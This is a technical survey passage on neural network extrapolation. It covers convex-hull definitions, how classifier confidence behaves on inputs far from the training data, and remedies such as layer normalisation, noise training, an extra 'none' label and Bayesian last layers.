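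Yousefzadeh and Mollick offer more direct evidence that the part of an image outside the hull matters. They replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the hull, and a trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. They take this to show that the extrapolation is meaningful. But the replacements are blurry mixtures of training images. Since the network did far better on the originals, which lie outside the hull, the experiment is also evidence against treating the hull as the limit of what a network can handle.

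They also looked at FICO's credit-risk data, on which simple models do as well as deep networks. Only 54% of the test examples were outside the hull, by an average of 1.5% of its width. Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks have an advantage on tasks that require more extrapolation. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two data sets that differ in many other ways.

### Curved data and the choice of coordinates

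Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the facts about high dimension but objects to the space in which others apply the hull test. For example, two units might each respond most strongly to a particular position along a line. On the line, every test position between two training positions is in their hull. In a plot of one unit's response against the other's, these positions trace a curve, but the hull is the straight segment between the curve's ends, so every test position is outside it.

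Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder to look for such hidden coordinates in trained networks. An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Here the input was the 128-unit last hidden layer of a digit or photograph classifier. The classifier was as accurate with the reconstruction as with the original when the narrow layer had eight units, and sometimes when it had four. With eight or fewer units, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images in that narrow layer.

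Yousefzadeh and Mollick had already dismissed this kind of argument as an appeal to an "imaginary feature space" for which there was no evidence. That reply no longer suffices, because Bonnasse-Gahot later supplied a concrete candidate. A better reply is that a curved change of coordinates can move points into the hull without changing the task. In the four-point example, the input (0.9, 0.25) is just outside the diamond. Replacing every vertical coordinate *y* with *y*³ moves the red points to heights of ±0.125 and the input to about 0.016, well inside the new diamond. The change is reversible, so any classifier can give exactly the same labels in the new coordinates. Preserving a classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the new coordinates are the right ones for a hull test.

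Balestriero and colleagues make a related point with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the convex hull of the others, but eight common methods for mapping the corners to two dimensions do not preserve this property.

In the space of the last hidden layer's outputs, each label's region is convex, as the first section explained. So if a test image's features lie in the hull of the features of training images that the network labels "cat", the network must label the test image "cat" too. The hull of the whole training set gives no such guarantee, because it mixes the classes. A hull in pixel space or in an autoencoder's narrow layer doesn't give one either.

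### Distance as a rival measure

The hull test also doesn't measure how far an input is from any training example. With 16 numbers in the autoencoder's narrow layer, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two measures. He fitted a logistic regression that used an image's distance to the nearest training image, whether it was inside the hull, and the interaction between the two to predict whether the network would classify it correctly. Distance contributed most, while being inside the hull helped in some of the networks and data sets but not reliably in others.

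The comparison favours distance somewhat, because the distances come from features that the classifier itself computed. An image that is hard for the network to classify is likely to land between the clusters of training images, far from all of them. Distance may then be a result of that difficulty rather than its cause. The pattern also did not hold for some distance measures in the fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers.

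A more basic problem with the hull is that membership can't predict errors if all the test images, both correctly and incorrectly classified, are outside it. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. Despite their paper's title, they present the result as a challenge to using the hull definition as an indicator of how well a model generalises. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with them on this point, although he says that networks interpolate and they say that networks extrapolate.

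Yousefzadeh keeps the definition but separates moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope. A CIFAR-10 network extrapolates moderately when it labels a new photograph of a cat, and beyond its scope when it labels a liver scan. The useful distinction is then between these two kinds of extrapolation, though he acknowledges that the line between them is hard to draw exactly.

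### Newer measures

*Everything all at once* (2025), which studies the health effects of exposure to several pesticides at once, replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded one, using a ratio from Antonelli and Zigler. For a hypothetical change from an observed exposure to a new value, the ratio is the distance from the new value to the hull divided by the size of the change. In the four-point example, moving from the red point (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) is a change of 1 unit that ends 0.32 from the hull, so the ratio is 0.32. A small ratio does not guarantee safety, because parts of the hull may contain no data.

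The definition of extrapolation can also depend on sample size, if it includes inputs that are merely extreme relative to the sample. Engelke and colleagues describe a method for this case, by Buriticá and Engelke, which controls the relative error beyond the range of the data, up to a limit that depends on the number of examples.

How far a model can safely extrapolate may also depend on the target function. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error rates outside the training domain for polynomials and for deep networks that predict numbers, and the size of the permitted domain depends on how regular that function is. If so, a measure that uses only the positions of the training inputs can't determine how far a model can safely extrapolate.

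Rocha and colleagues give an example in which distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether an input can be answered. Their target function repeats with a period of 2π in one quantity, and the training data cover 61% of a period. Some distant inputs therefore have the same answer as inputs among the training data. A formula with the right period answered these with an error of only about 10⁻¹⁶. Yet they were farther from the training data on average (1.16) than the inputs whose answers the data did not determine (0.82). A program that declined to answer distant inputs would have rejected mostly inputs that the formula could answer. Rocha and colleagues propose asking instead whether the data, together with a known law, determine the answer. This is the most exact of the newer measures, but it can't be used for tasks such as classifying photographs of cats, where no such law is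 known.

### Which parts of the boundary matter

If "outside" means outside the convex hull of the training data, the label of almost every test point depends on how the boundary extends beyond the hull, but only a short way beyond it. The average CIFAR-10 test image is a tenth of the hull's width away from the hull, so the cones and distant rays described in earlier sections have little to do with test accuracy. If distance from the training examples is the better guide, the boundary needs to be right mainly near those examples, whether or not the nearby region is inside the hull. If "outside" means drawn from a different distribution, ordinary test data are inside by definition, and the boundary's shape elsewhere matters only when the source of the data changes.

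An experiment could separate the effect of being outside the training data's convex hull from the effect of distance to the data by changing the training set instead of the test input. The task would need a known true boundary and few enough dimensions, perhaps ten, that many test points start inside the hull. For each chosen test point, one version of the training set would omit the examples beyond a hyperplane through the point, chosen so that the point's nearest neighbours remain. This puts the point outside the hull without changing its distance from the data. A second version would omit the nearest neighbours but keep the point inside the hull. A third would omit the same number of examples at random, as a control. Networks trained on the first version should make more errors at the chosen points than the control networks if hull membership matters, and networks trained on the second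 should do so if distance matters.

Repeating this with ReLU networks, sigmoid networks and Gaussian kernels would also test the role of boundary shape. These methods extend their boundaries beyond the training data in different ways. If those differences affect classification just outside the hull, the methods' error rates should differ more after the first kind of omission than after the control.

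## Whether confidence rises or falls far from the data

Low confidence could warn users that an input is unlike the training data, but only if confidence falls on such inputs. The theorem of Hein and colleagues shows that a ReLU network's confidence instead tends to 1 along almost every ray. But in experiments reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's prediction usually moved closer to one fixed answer as images or text became less like the training data. For most classifiers, that answer has low confidence.

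### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues call this fixed answer the optimal constant solution. It is the best single prediction for a network that has to ignore its input, meaning the one with the lowest average training loss:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With this loss, the best constant gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. Ten equally common labels get 10% each, and each colour in the four-point example gets 50%. If 90% of the training images show cats, the constant gives "cat" 90%, and a network that reverted to it completely would classify random noise as a cat with 90% confidence.

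Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, training convolutional networks on images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, clip art of household objects, skin lesions photographed in other countries, blurred faces and reviews by new customers. Some networks were ordinary classifiers, some used a squared-error loss to predict the reward for choosing each label, and some predicted a number and a standard deviation.

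To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The score was this classifier's average confidence that the test inputs came from the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution. The predictions tended to be closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores, and this held fairly consistently across losses, network designs and types of data.

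A simpler explanation would be that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs. The two explanations can't be distinguished using ordinary classifiers trained on balanced labels, because equal scores give the same probabilities as the optimal constant solution. They can be distinguished using networks that predict a standard deviation, which grew as the inputs became less familiar, as the optimal constant solution requires.

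Some choices in the experiments favour the result. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant. The score also has a maximum of 1, so a test set that differs slightly but recognisably from the training data can get the same score as one that is very far from it.

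### Inputs that do not follow the trend

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they altered MNIST digits slightly to mislead the classifier. The altered digits were less like the training data than ordinary ones, but the network's predictions for them were farther from the constant. The second exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its predictions approached the constant when the faces were blurred, but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The noise made the network predict higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

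Hein and colleagues' measurements support the general trend but show that confidence can stay far above that of the optimal constant solution. They gave ordinary networks images from unrelated collections, as well as noise that they had blurred and stretched to full contrast. All four networks were less confident on average about each of these than about held-out images of the kind they had trained on. But the CIFAR-10 network was still 82.5% confident about the noise, compared with 10% for the optimal constant solution. It was more confident about the noise than about photographs of classrooms (73.8%).

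Confidence can also be high close to an input where it is low. When Hein and colleagues searched for high-confidence images around each noise image, changing pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, each of the four ordinary networks reached an average confidence of 100%. Neither the noise nor the altered images looked like anything in the training data. The trend found by Kang and colleagues therefore describes typical unfamiliar inputs, and an attacker can search for exceptions.

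### When only the biases are left

Let φ be the features that a layer receives, *W* its weights and *b* its biases. If *W*φ is close to zero, the layer's output depends almost entirely on *b*, so it barely changes with the input. Kang and colleagues looked for this effect in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs as the unfamiliar inputs.

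In the later layers, the average squared length of *W*φ fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased. The features were pointing in directions that contribute little to *W*φ. For example, the feature vectors (3, 0.1) and (0.2, 3) are about equally long, but a unit with weights (1, 0) receives 3 from the first and only 0.2 from the second. Training makes the weights respond to the feature directions that training inputs produce. Kang and colleagues confirmed that a smaller share of the feature vector's length lay in the weights' main directions when the input was unfamiliar.

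They also calculated what the networks would output if *W*φ were zero at one of the last layers, so that only the biases there and the layers after it contributed. The result was close to the optimal constant solution, both for a network trained with cross-entropy and for one trained to predict rewards. This makes sense because the biases can't depend on the input. The misleading digits fit the same explanation, since their feature vectors were longer than those of ordinary digits in every layer measured. On sketches and other artistic renditions, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern as the smaller networks.

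Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers deep ReLU networks for two labels, with no biases except possibly one at the end. Earlier work had shown that long training pushes the weights of sufficiently deep and wide networks of this type towards matrices that respond mainly to a single direction. Kang and colleagues proved that if an input's features have only a small component along that direction in any layer, the final output is small. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs have this property, but Kang and colleagues do not prove it.

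They also proved that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. If all four points in the four-point example have the same margin, their labels sum to zero, so an input with no remaining signal gets 50% for each colour. In general, the bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the narrowest-margin points have about the same mixture of labels as the whole training set.

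### Direction and length

The theorem by Hein and colleagues covers inputs whose length grows without limit while their direction stays fixed. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues mostly change an input's direction, by rotating, blurring or redrawing an image, and their theory limits every input to a length of at most 1.

Both results can hold for the same network. In a given direction, a ReLU network's scores grow in proportion to the input's length, apart from the bounded effect of the biases, and so does the lead of the highest score over the second highest. In these terms, Kang and colleagues found that the lead per unit of length tends to be small in unfamiliar directions, while the theorem requires only that it isn't zero. With two labels and a lead of 0.01 per unit of length, the confidence is 52.5% at a length of 10 and 99.995% at a length of 1,000. The biases can matter at a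 length of 10, but they hardly matter once the length is large enough.

If each of an image's *d* numbers lies between 0 and 1, the image can be at most about 1.73 times as long as uniform random noise. The longest possible image is entirely white and has length √*d*, while the noise has a length of about √(*d*/3). Of the four ordinary networks for which Hein and colleagues lengthened noise, only the MNIST network typically reached 99.9% confidence within the 1.73 limit.

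This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. The networks also stayed highly confident when Hein and colleagues moved the lengthened noise back into the valid range. For the CIFAR-10 network, whose noise typically had to become 8.1 times as long, moving it back sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, which leaves an almost white image with scattered darker specks. Such an image is valid and very unlike a photograph, but the network's output doesn't return to the constant.

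Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, offer another explanation of why networks tend to give constant predictions for high-dimensional inputs. Their analysis of infinitely wide networks suggests that, when the input has very many dimensions, a ReLU network's tangent kernel barely changes until the input vector becomes quite long, so most unfamiliar inputs fall in a range where the predictions barely change either. They add that their proof that predictions can grow without limit uses training inputs that point in similar directions, while high-dimensional inputs are usually almost perpendicular to each other. This second reason is doubtful for raw images, because pixel values are never negative. Even two independent images of uniform noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with 0 for perpendicular vectors. The reason becomes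 more plausible after subtracting the average image.

### Normalising inputs and layers

Some networks rescale their inputs or features, and certain kinds of rescaling prevent the growth altogether. Suppose a program divides every input by its length before the network *f* receives it. For a point *tu* on a ray, with *u* of length 1 and *t* positive, the scores are

$$f\!\left(\frac{tu}{\|tu\|}\right) = f\!\left(\frac{tu}{t}\right) = f(u)$$

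The distance *t* cancels, so the scores, the label and the confidence are all constant along the ray. Confidence no longer rises with distance, but a network that is 99% confident at distance 1 is still 99% confident at distance one million. The classifier also loses all information about the input's length, so it can't learn a task in which red points surround the origin and blue points form a ring around them.

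Other forms of normalisation have less effect on confidence far from the data. Many programs subtract each pixel's average over the training set and divide by its standard deviation. These are fixed numbers, so the step is an affine map, the classifier remains piecewise linear, and the theorem still applies. Batch normalisation is also an affine map once the network is trained, because it then uses averages and spreads stored during training. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that batch normalisation keeps the scores within bounds on the training data but not necessarily elsewhere.

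Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, uses the current input instead. It takes the numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the layer computes *Wx* + *b* and the input is *tu*, let *a* and *c* be the vectors *Wu* and *b* with their means subtracted. The normalised vector is then

$$\frac{ta + c}{\mathrm{sd}(ta + c)} = \frac{a + c/t}{\mathrm{sd}(a + c/t)} \longrightarrow \frac{a}{\mathrm{sd}(a)}$$

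The scores therefore approach a limit along the ray, unless *a* is zero. If all later layers receive only this normalised vector, confidence can't approach 1 just because the input gets longer, though its limit can still be high. The normalised vector has length √*n*, which is about 11.3 for 128 units. If the last layer directly follows the normalisation, and two labels have equal biases and weights that differ by a vector of length 1, one label's lead over the other can reach 11.3. With only two labels, that lead gives a confidence of 99.999%.

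Ziomek and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite range for all inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. They also show that the bound depends on the training procedure, because some weights that minimise the training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

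In one experiment, networks with two hidden layers learned to predict a structural property of proteins. They trained on proteins with a surface area below a threshold and were tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins of the familiar size, the difference was at most two percentage points. Networks with layer normalisation were also better at estimating ages from faces in an ethnic category missing from the training data. Both tasks involve predicting numbers, and the limit that layer normalisation puts on outputs helped because extreme predictions were wrong. The limit would hurt if the true values kept growing.

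Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and neither, so normalisation doesn't explain the return to a constant that they observed. Their largest image network was a ResNet-50 and their only transformer was DistilBERT, so these results don't show whether current models, which have trained on far more varied data, behave the same way. The theorem's notion of distance has no direct equivalent for a language model, because each symbol enters as one vector from a fixed list. A user can write a stranger or longer prompt but can't increase the magnitude of any of those vectors.

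Rocha and colleagues argue that an output that returns to a constant can be more dangerous than one that grows without limit, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurdly large one. This objection is stronger for networks that predict numbers than for classifiers. If a network predicts the average age of 35, the prediction looks like any other estimate, whereas a probability of 10% for each of ten labels is recognisably uncertain.

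### Training on noise

A direct remedy is to train the classifier to have low confidence on inputs that certainly don't belong to any class. Hein and colleagues made such inputs by blurring images of random pixels and training images with shuffled pixels. They added a term to the training loss that penalises the log of the highest class probability on this noise. The term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

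Random noise images cover only a tiny part of the space, so a stronger version searches within 0.3 per pixel of each one for the image on which the network is most confident, then penalises the confidence there. The table gives average confidence, in per cent, for three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (held out) | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
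| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

Both versions lower confidence on noise of the kind used in training, but only the stronger one also lowers it on deliberately altered noise. Neither lowers confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's much more than noise does. Because this method changes the weights, it can change the predicted label of any input, although test error barely changed (8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with worst-case noise).

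The theorem still applies because the method produces a ReLU network, but confidence typically rises farther from the data. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, from 28.1 to 49.8 for house numbers, and to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

### An extra label for distant inputs

Rashid and colleagues instead change the formula for the scores. They add a label for "none of these", and compute its score from the squares of the last hidden layer's outputs $h_i$:

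$$s_{\text{none}} = \sum_i w_i h_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

The ordinary scores are linear in $h_i$, so if these outputs grow along a ray, the new score eventually exceeds all the ordinary ones. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the predicted label becomes "none" along almost every ray. This method therefore changes the labels of distant inputs, but the network still assigns the new label very high confidence.

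An extra label with an ordinary linear score has no such guarantee. Rashid and colleagues compared it with the squared score using random images multiplied by 10,000. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test images, then counted how many of the distant images it accepted. The squared score accepted none, for networks trained on any of five data sets. For CIFAR-10, an ordinary network accepted all of them, while the linear version accepted an average of 20% over five runs, with an error bar of 20 points. One run that accepted every image and four that accepted none would give those figures.

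The linear and squared versions did about equally well on more realistic unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, they accepted 5.7% and 6.0% of these images, compared with 51.1% for the ordinary network. Both had trained on 300,000 unrelated images labelled "none". This training seems to account for the improvement on realistic images, while the squares seem to account for the guarantee far from the data. A method that fits normal distributions to the features also rejected every distant image but accepted 38.0% of the realistic ones, so rejecting distant images is little evidence that a method will reject inputs just outside the data.

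The squared score is lowest when the features are zero, and Kang and colleagues found that features tend to shrink on unfamiliar images. Whether such images get the label "none" depends on the bias *b* and the training examples.

Kang and colleagues propose a way to use the shrinking features. Suppose a network can choose one of ten labels or abstain, and the reward is 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the network predicts the reward of each choice, the optimal constant solution for every label is

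$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

Abstaining always has a reward of 0, so a network whose predictions return to the constant will abstain. In experiments by Kang and colleagues on four data sets, these networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, and earned increasingly more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it fails when predictions don't return to the constant, and Kang and colleagues don't claim that it beats the best existing methods.

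### A Bayesian last layer

The third remedy changes the confidence and, with two labels, leaves every label as it was. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, start from the observation that training data don't fix the weights exactly. They replace the trained weights μ of the last layer with a normal distribution around them. Its covariance matrix Σ is large in directions where changing the weights would barely affect the training loss. Averaging the prediction over this distribution gives, to a good approximation, a confidence based on the score

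$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top h(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x)}}$$

where *h*(*x*) lists the last hidden layer's outputs. The denominator is always positive, so *z* has the same sign as the original score, and the decision boundary doesn't move. Far away, the numerator can grow at most in proportion to the length of *h*, and the denominator grows at least that fast if the smallest eigenvalue λ of Σ is positive. Their ratio therefore never exceeds

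$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}}$$

The Bayesian treatment also works on a network that someone has already trained.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on pairs of easily confused classes, with noise images multiplied by 100. Average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6% for the CIFAR-10 pair and from 100% to 67.5% for the MNIST pair. Confidence on ordinary test images fell too, from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair. A wider distribution of weights lowers confidence everywhere, so the width must balance low confidence on noise against higher confidence on ordinary images. They chose the width partly by looking at confidence on uniform noise, which makes the test on scaled-up noise somewhat easier.

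The theorem covers only two labels. With more labels, the averaging can change the predicted label, and there is no guarantee far from the data. On noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for the full CIFAR-10 task, but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. A version that treats all layers this way, which needs more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

The two-unit network for the four points, with score |*x*| − 0.75 for blue, shows how the methods differ. In the version with the extra label, red has a score of 0 and "none" has a score of 0.1*x*² − 1. In the Bayesian version, each of the two output weights has a variance of 1 and the bias is fixed.

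| Version of the network | (1.5, 0) | (10, 0) | (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | blue, 68% | blue, 99.99% | blue, 100% |
| Input divided by its length | blue, 56% | blue, 56% | blue, 56% |
| Extra label | blue, 59% | blue, 56% | none, 100% |
| Bayesian last layer | blue, 63% | blue, 81% | blue, 83% |

The Bayesian version is more confident far from the training point than at it. The theorem guarantees only that confidence far away approaches a limit below 100%. Increasing the variance to 4 lowers confidence in both places, but it remains higher far away.

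Directly above the data, at (0, 100), all four versions predict red. Both hidden units output zero there, as they do at the red training points, so neither the squared score nor the Bayesian denominator grows with distance. The Bayesian version gives 68% at both (0, 0.5) and (0, 100), and the version with the extra label gives 54% at both.

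## When a boundary continues correctly

A network's labels far from the training data are correct only if its boundary continues as the true boundary does, and lowering its confidence there doesn't correct them. In the parabola example, a ReLU network failed because its boundary became straight while the true one kept bending. One remedy is to use a classifier whose boundary has a different shape. Another is to keep a simple boundary but draw it in coordinates where the true boundary is also simple. The evidence mostly favours changing the coordinates, but also shows that well-chosen coordinates are not enough on their own.

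### How soon a trained network becomes straight

A ReLU network with finitely many pieces must become linear along every ray, but its last crease could be a million units away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how quickly training makes a network straight. Their theorem covers infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which start from random weights and learn by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps to minimise squared error. Along a ray in direction *v*, the output *f* of such a network satisfies

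$$\frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} \longrightarrow \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

for every step *h* > 0. The final slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The distance needed to come within ε of this slope grows in proportion to 1/ε. Counting pieces could not have given this result, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many creases.

Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, with one or three hidden layers of 64 to 512 units, to fit quadratic functions and sums of cosines, square roots or absolute values. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they followed 5,000 random directions from the edge of the training data out to about ten times its range, and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction. More than 96% of these lines had an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect fit.

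A prediction that bends slightly near the data could still pass that threshold. The threshold does separate a line from an exact parabola, which has an *R*² of 0.956 over the same stretch, and from a square root, which has 0.983. The networks generally failed to continue the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, but with suitable settings they succeeded on the absolute-value targets, which are straight along every ray from the origin.

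The models in these experiments predict numbers rather than labels. If a two-label classifier's score is linear along a ray beyond the edge of the data, the ray can cross the decision boundary at most once there. The theorem doesn't establish this linearity for most classifiers, because they are trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error.

### Missing directions

A straight continuation can be exactly right if the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, with *d* inputs, 2*d* examples are enough for their infinitely wide network to learn a linear target everywhere, provided the examples include *d* perpendicular vectors and the opposite of each. The four-point example has this layout, but its labels don't fit a linear target because opposite points have the same colour. A linear function with no constant would give them opposite values.

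A more practical version of the theorem requires training data in every direction from the origin, as in a box around it. In experiments with up to 32 inputs, Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets with input values up to 5 or 10 in magnitude, and tested them on values up to 50. The errors were small when the training data covered every direction, but much larger when one input was the same in every training example or when some inputs were always positive.

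*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) gives a small example of poor extrapolation. Six ReLU units learn the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. If all six creases start at 1, training adjusts every unit. If one crease starts at 2, just beyond the data, no training example switches that unit on, so its weights never change. The unit does switch on for test inputs above 2, where it adds an arbitrary amount to the output. The test error stayed higher than when all six creases started at 1, although the network had more than enough units to represent a line.

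The same problem can arise in photographs. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, so no image shows a camel on grass. A network trained on these images may extrapolate incorrectly to that combination, even if the true rule is linear in the two features.

The position of the origin matters too. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considered the reverse case, where all the training data move infinitely far away in one direction and the test input stays near the origin. Kim's theorem is that the same kind of infinitely wide network then becomes quadratic near the origin. This is compatible with linearity far away because the creases of randomly initialised units cluster around the origin. A finite ReLU network could only approximate the curve with many small bends.

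A network that receives the calendar year as a raw number has roughly this arrangement, since its data lie far from year zero. Subtracting the average year centres the data on the origin. Kim's result is theoretical. In its limit, all the training points have nearly identical features, so the proof adds a small regularising term to keep the equations solvable. The theorem also gives no reason to expect the quadratic to match the true function.

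### Moving the curve into the inputs

Xu and colleagues proposed that networks extrapolate well when their design or inputs already contain the necessary curves, so that the trained parts have only nearly linear steps to learn. One of their examples is finding the shortest path through a graph. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the shortest known distance to each node *u*:

$$d_k(u) = \min_v \big[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big]$$

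The shortest distance to a node can be calculated by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the link from that neighbour, then taking the minimum of these sums. A graph network with the minimum built in only has to learn the addition, which is linear. One that sums over the neighbours has to learn the minimum itself. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70, and the networks with the built-in minimum did better.

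They obtained a similar improvement by changing only the inputs. Networks that predicted the motion of bodies under gravity from masses, positions and velocities did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one times the displacement to it from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. These quantities add no information, because they follow from the original inputs. But a body's acceleration is a constant times the sum of these quantities, and the networks extrapolated better with them. The change made less difference within the training range.

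### A circle seen only along an arc

Suppose, for example, that a classifier's true boundary is a circle of radius 5 around the origin, with red inside and blue outside. All the training data lie close to the arc from (−3, 4) over the top to (3, 4), which is about a fifth of the circle. Let a network's score for blue be *y* − *g*(*x*), where *g* is a ReLU network that follows the arc closely and has all its creases between *x* = −3 and *x* = 3.

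The network's boundary then continues roughly along the tangents at the ends of the arc. On the right, the tangent is the line 3*x* + 4*y* = 25. One unit beyond the end of the arc, this line is only 0.1 from the circle, but five units beyond, at (7, 1), it is 2.07 away.

The larger error is below the circle. The two tangents spread apart as they descend, so the red region never closes. Far from the origin, it fills a downward wedge covering 30% of all directions, although the correct label at that distance is always blue. At (0, −100) the score is about −105, so the network predicts red with a confidence of almost exactly 1.

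Suppose the classifier now receives only the squared radius, *r*² = *x*² + *y*², and its score is linear in *r*². Its boundary must then be a circle around the origin. If the outermost red training point is at radius 4.9 and the innermost blue one is at 5.1, every boundary that fits the data lies between those radii. The boundary is therefore off by at most 0.1 all the way around the circle, including the four fifths without data.

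Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a general version of this for predicting numbers. Let φ(*x*) be the features and *f* the true function. If the model can represent a function *g*\* with

$$g^*(\varphi(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

and noiseless training data determine *g*\* uniquely, the trained model is exactly right everywhere. The equation has to hold for every possible input, so the lemma assumes something about inputs outside the data that the data can't confirm.

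In the circle example, the assumption also fixes the position of the centre. If the features are *x*, *y* and *r*², a linear score can produce a circle with any centre and radius, so the arc has to determine both. Suppose the fitted circle passes through both ends of the arc but is 0.1 too low in the middle. Its radius is then 5.45 and its lowest point is at *y* = −6 instead of −5, so the error on the far side is ten times as large. An arc 2 units wide rises only 0.1 above its ends, so the same error would make the fitted boundary almost straight.

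The true boundary might not be a circle. The parabola *y* = 5 − *x*²/10 stays within 0.1 of the circle along the whole arc, but it opens downwards without end. If it is the true boundary, (0, −100) is red, so the ReLU network labels that point correctly and the classifier that uses *r*² does not.

### Rival continuations

Aguilar and colleagues calculated when data from a limited range can distinguish two such candidates. Suppose there are *n* measurements with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and the candidates differ by at most ε within the range (as a root mean square). Any method of choosing between them has some probability of being right when the first candidate is true, and another when the second is true. The smaller of these is at most

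$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as in the GELU. For the heights of the circle and the parabola between *x* = −3 and 3, ε is about 0.032. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.5, the limit is 63%, little better than guessing. With noise of 0.05 it is 99.9%, which is hardly a limit. The result therefore matters only when noise hides the difference between the candidates. Even then, it compares just two known functions, and ruling out the parabola would leave infinitely many other curves that fit the arc.

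In one of the paper's low-noise experiments, two networks of the same design learned sin *x* from inputs between −π and π. One received *x*, and the other received sin *x* and cos *x*. Both had an average error of 0.3% within that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error rose to 155.9%, while the second's stayed at 0.3%. The comparison is less impressive because the second network only had to copy one of its inputs, sin *x*.

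On a task with several periodic inputs, features whose frequency was 10% too low gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the right frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs. Within the range, the wrong frequency had a slightly lower error than the right one (0.004 against 0.008), so someone who chose features by their fit would have picked the wrong ones. In another test with four interacting inputs, supplying correct features for only some of them gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599, which was worse than the 0.353 for raw inputs.

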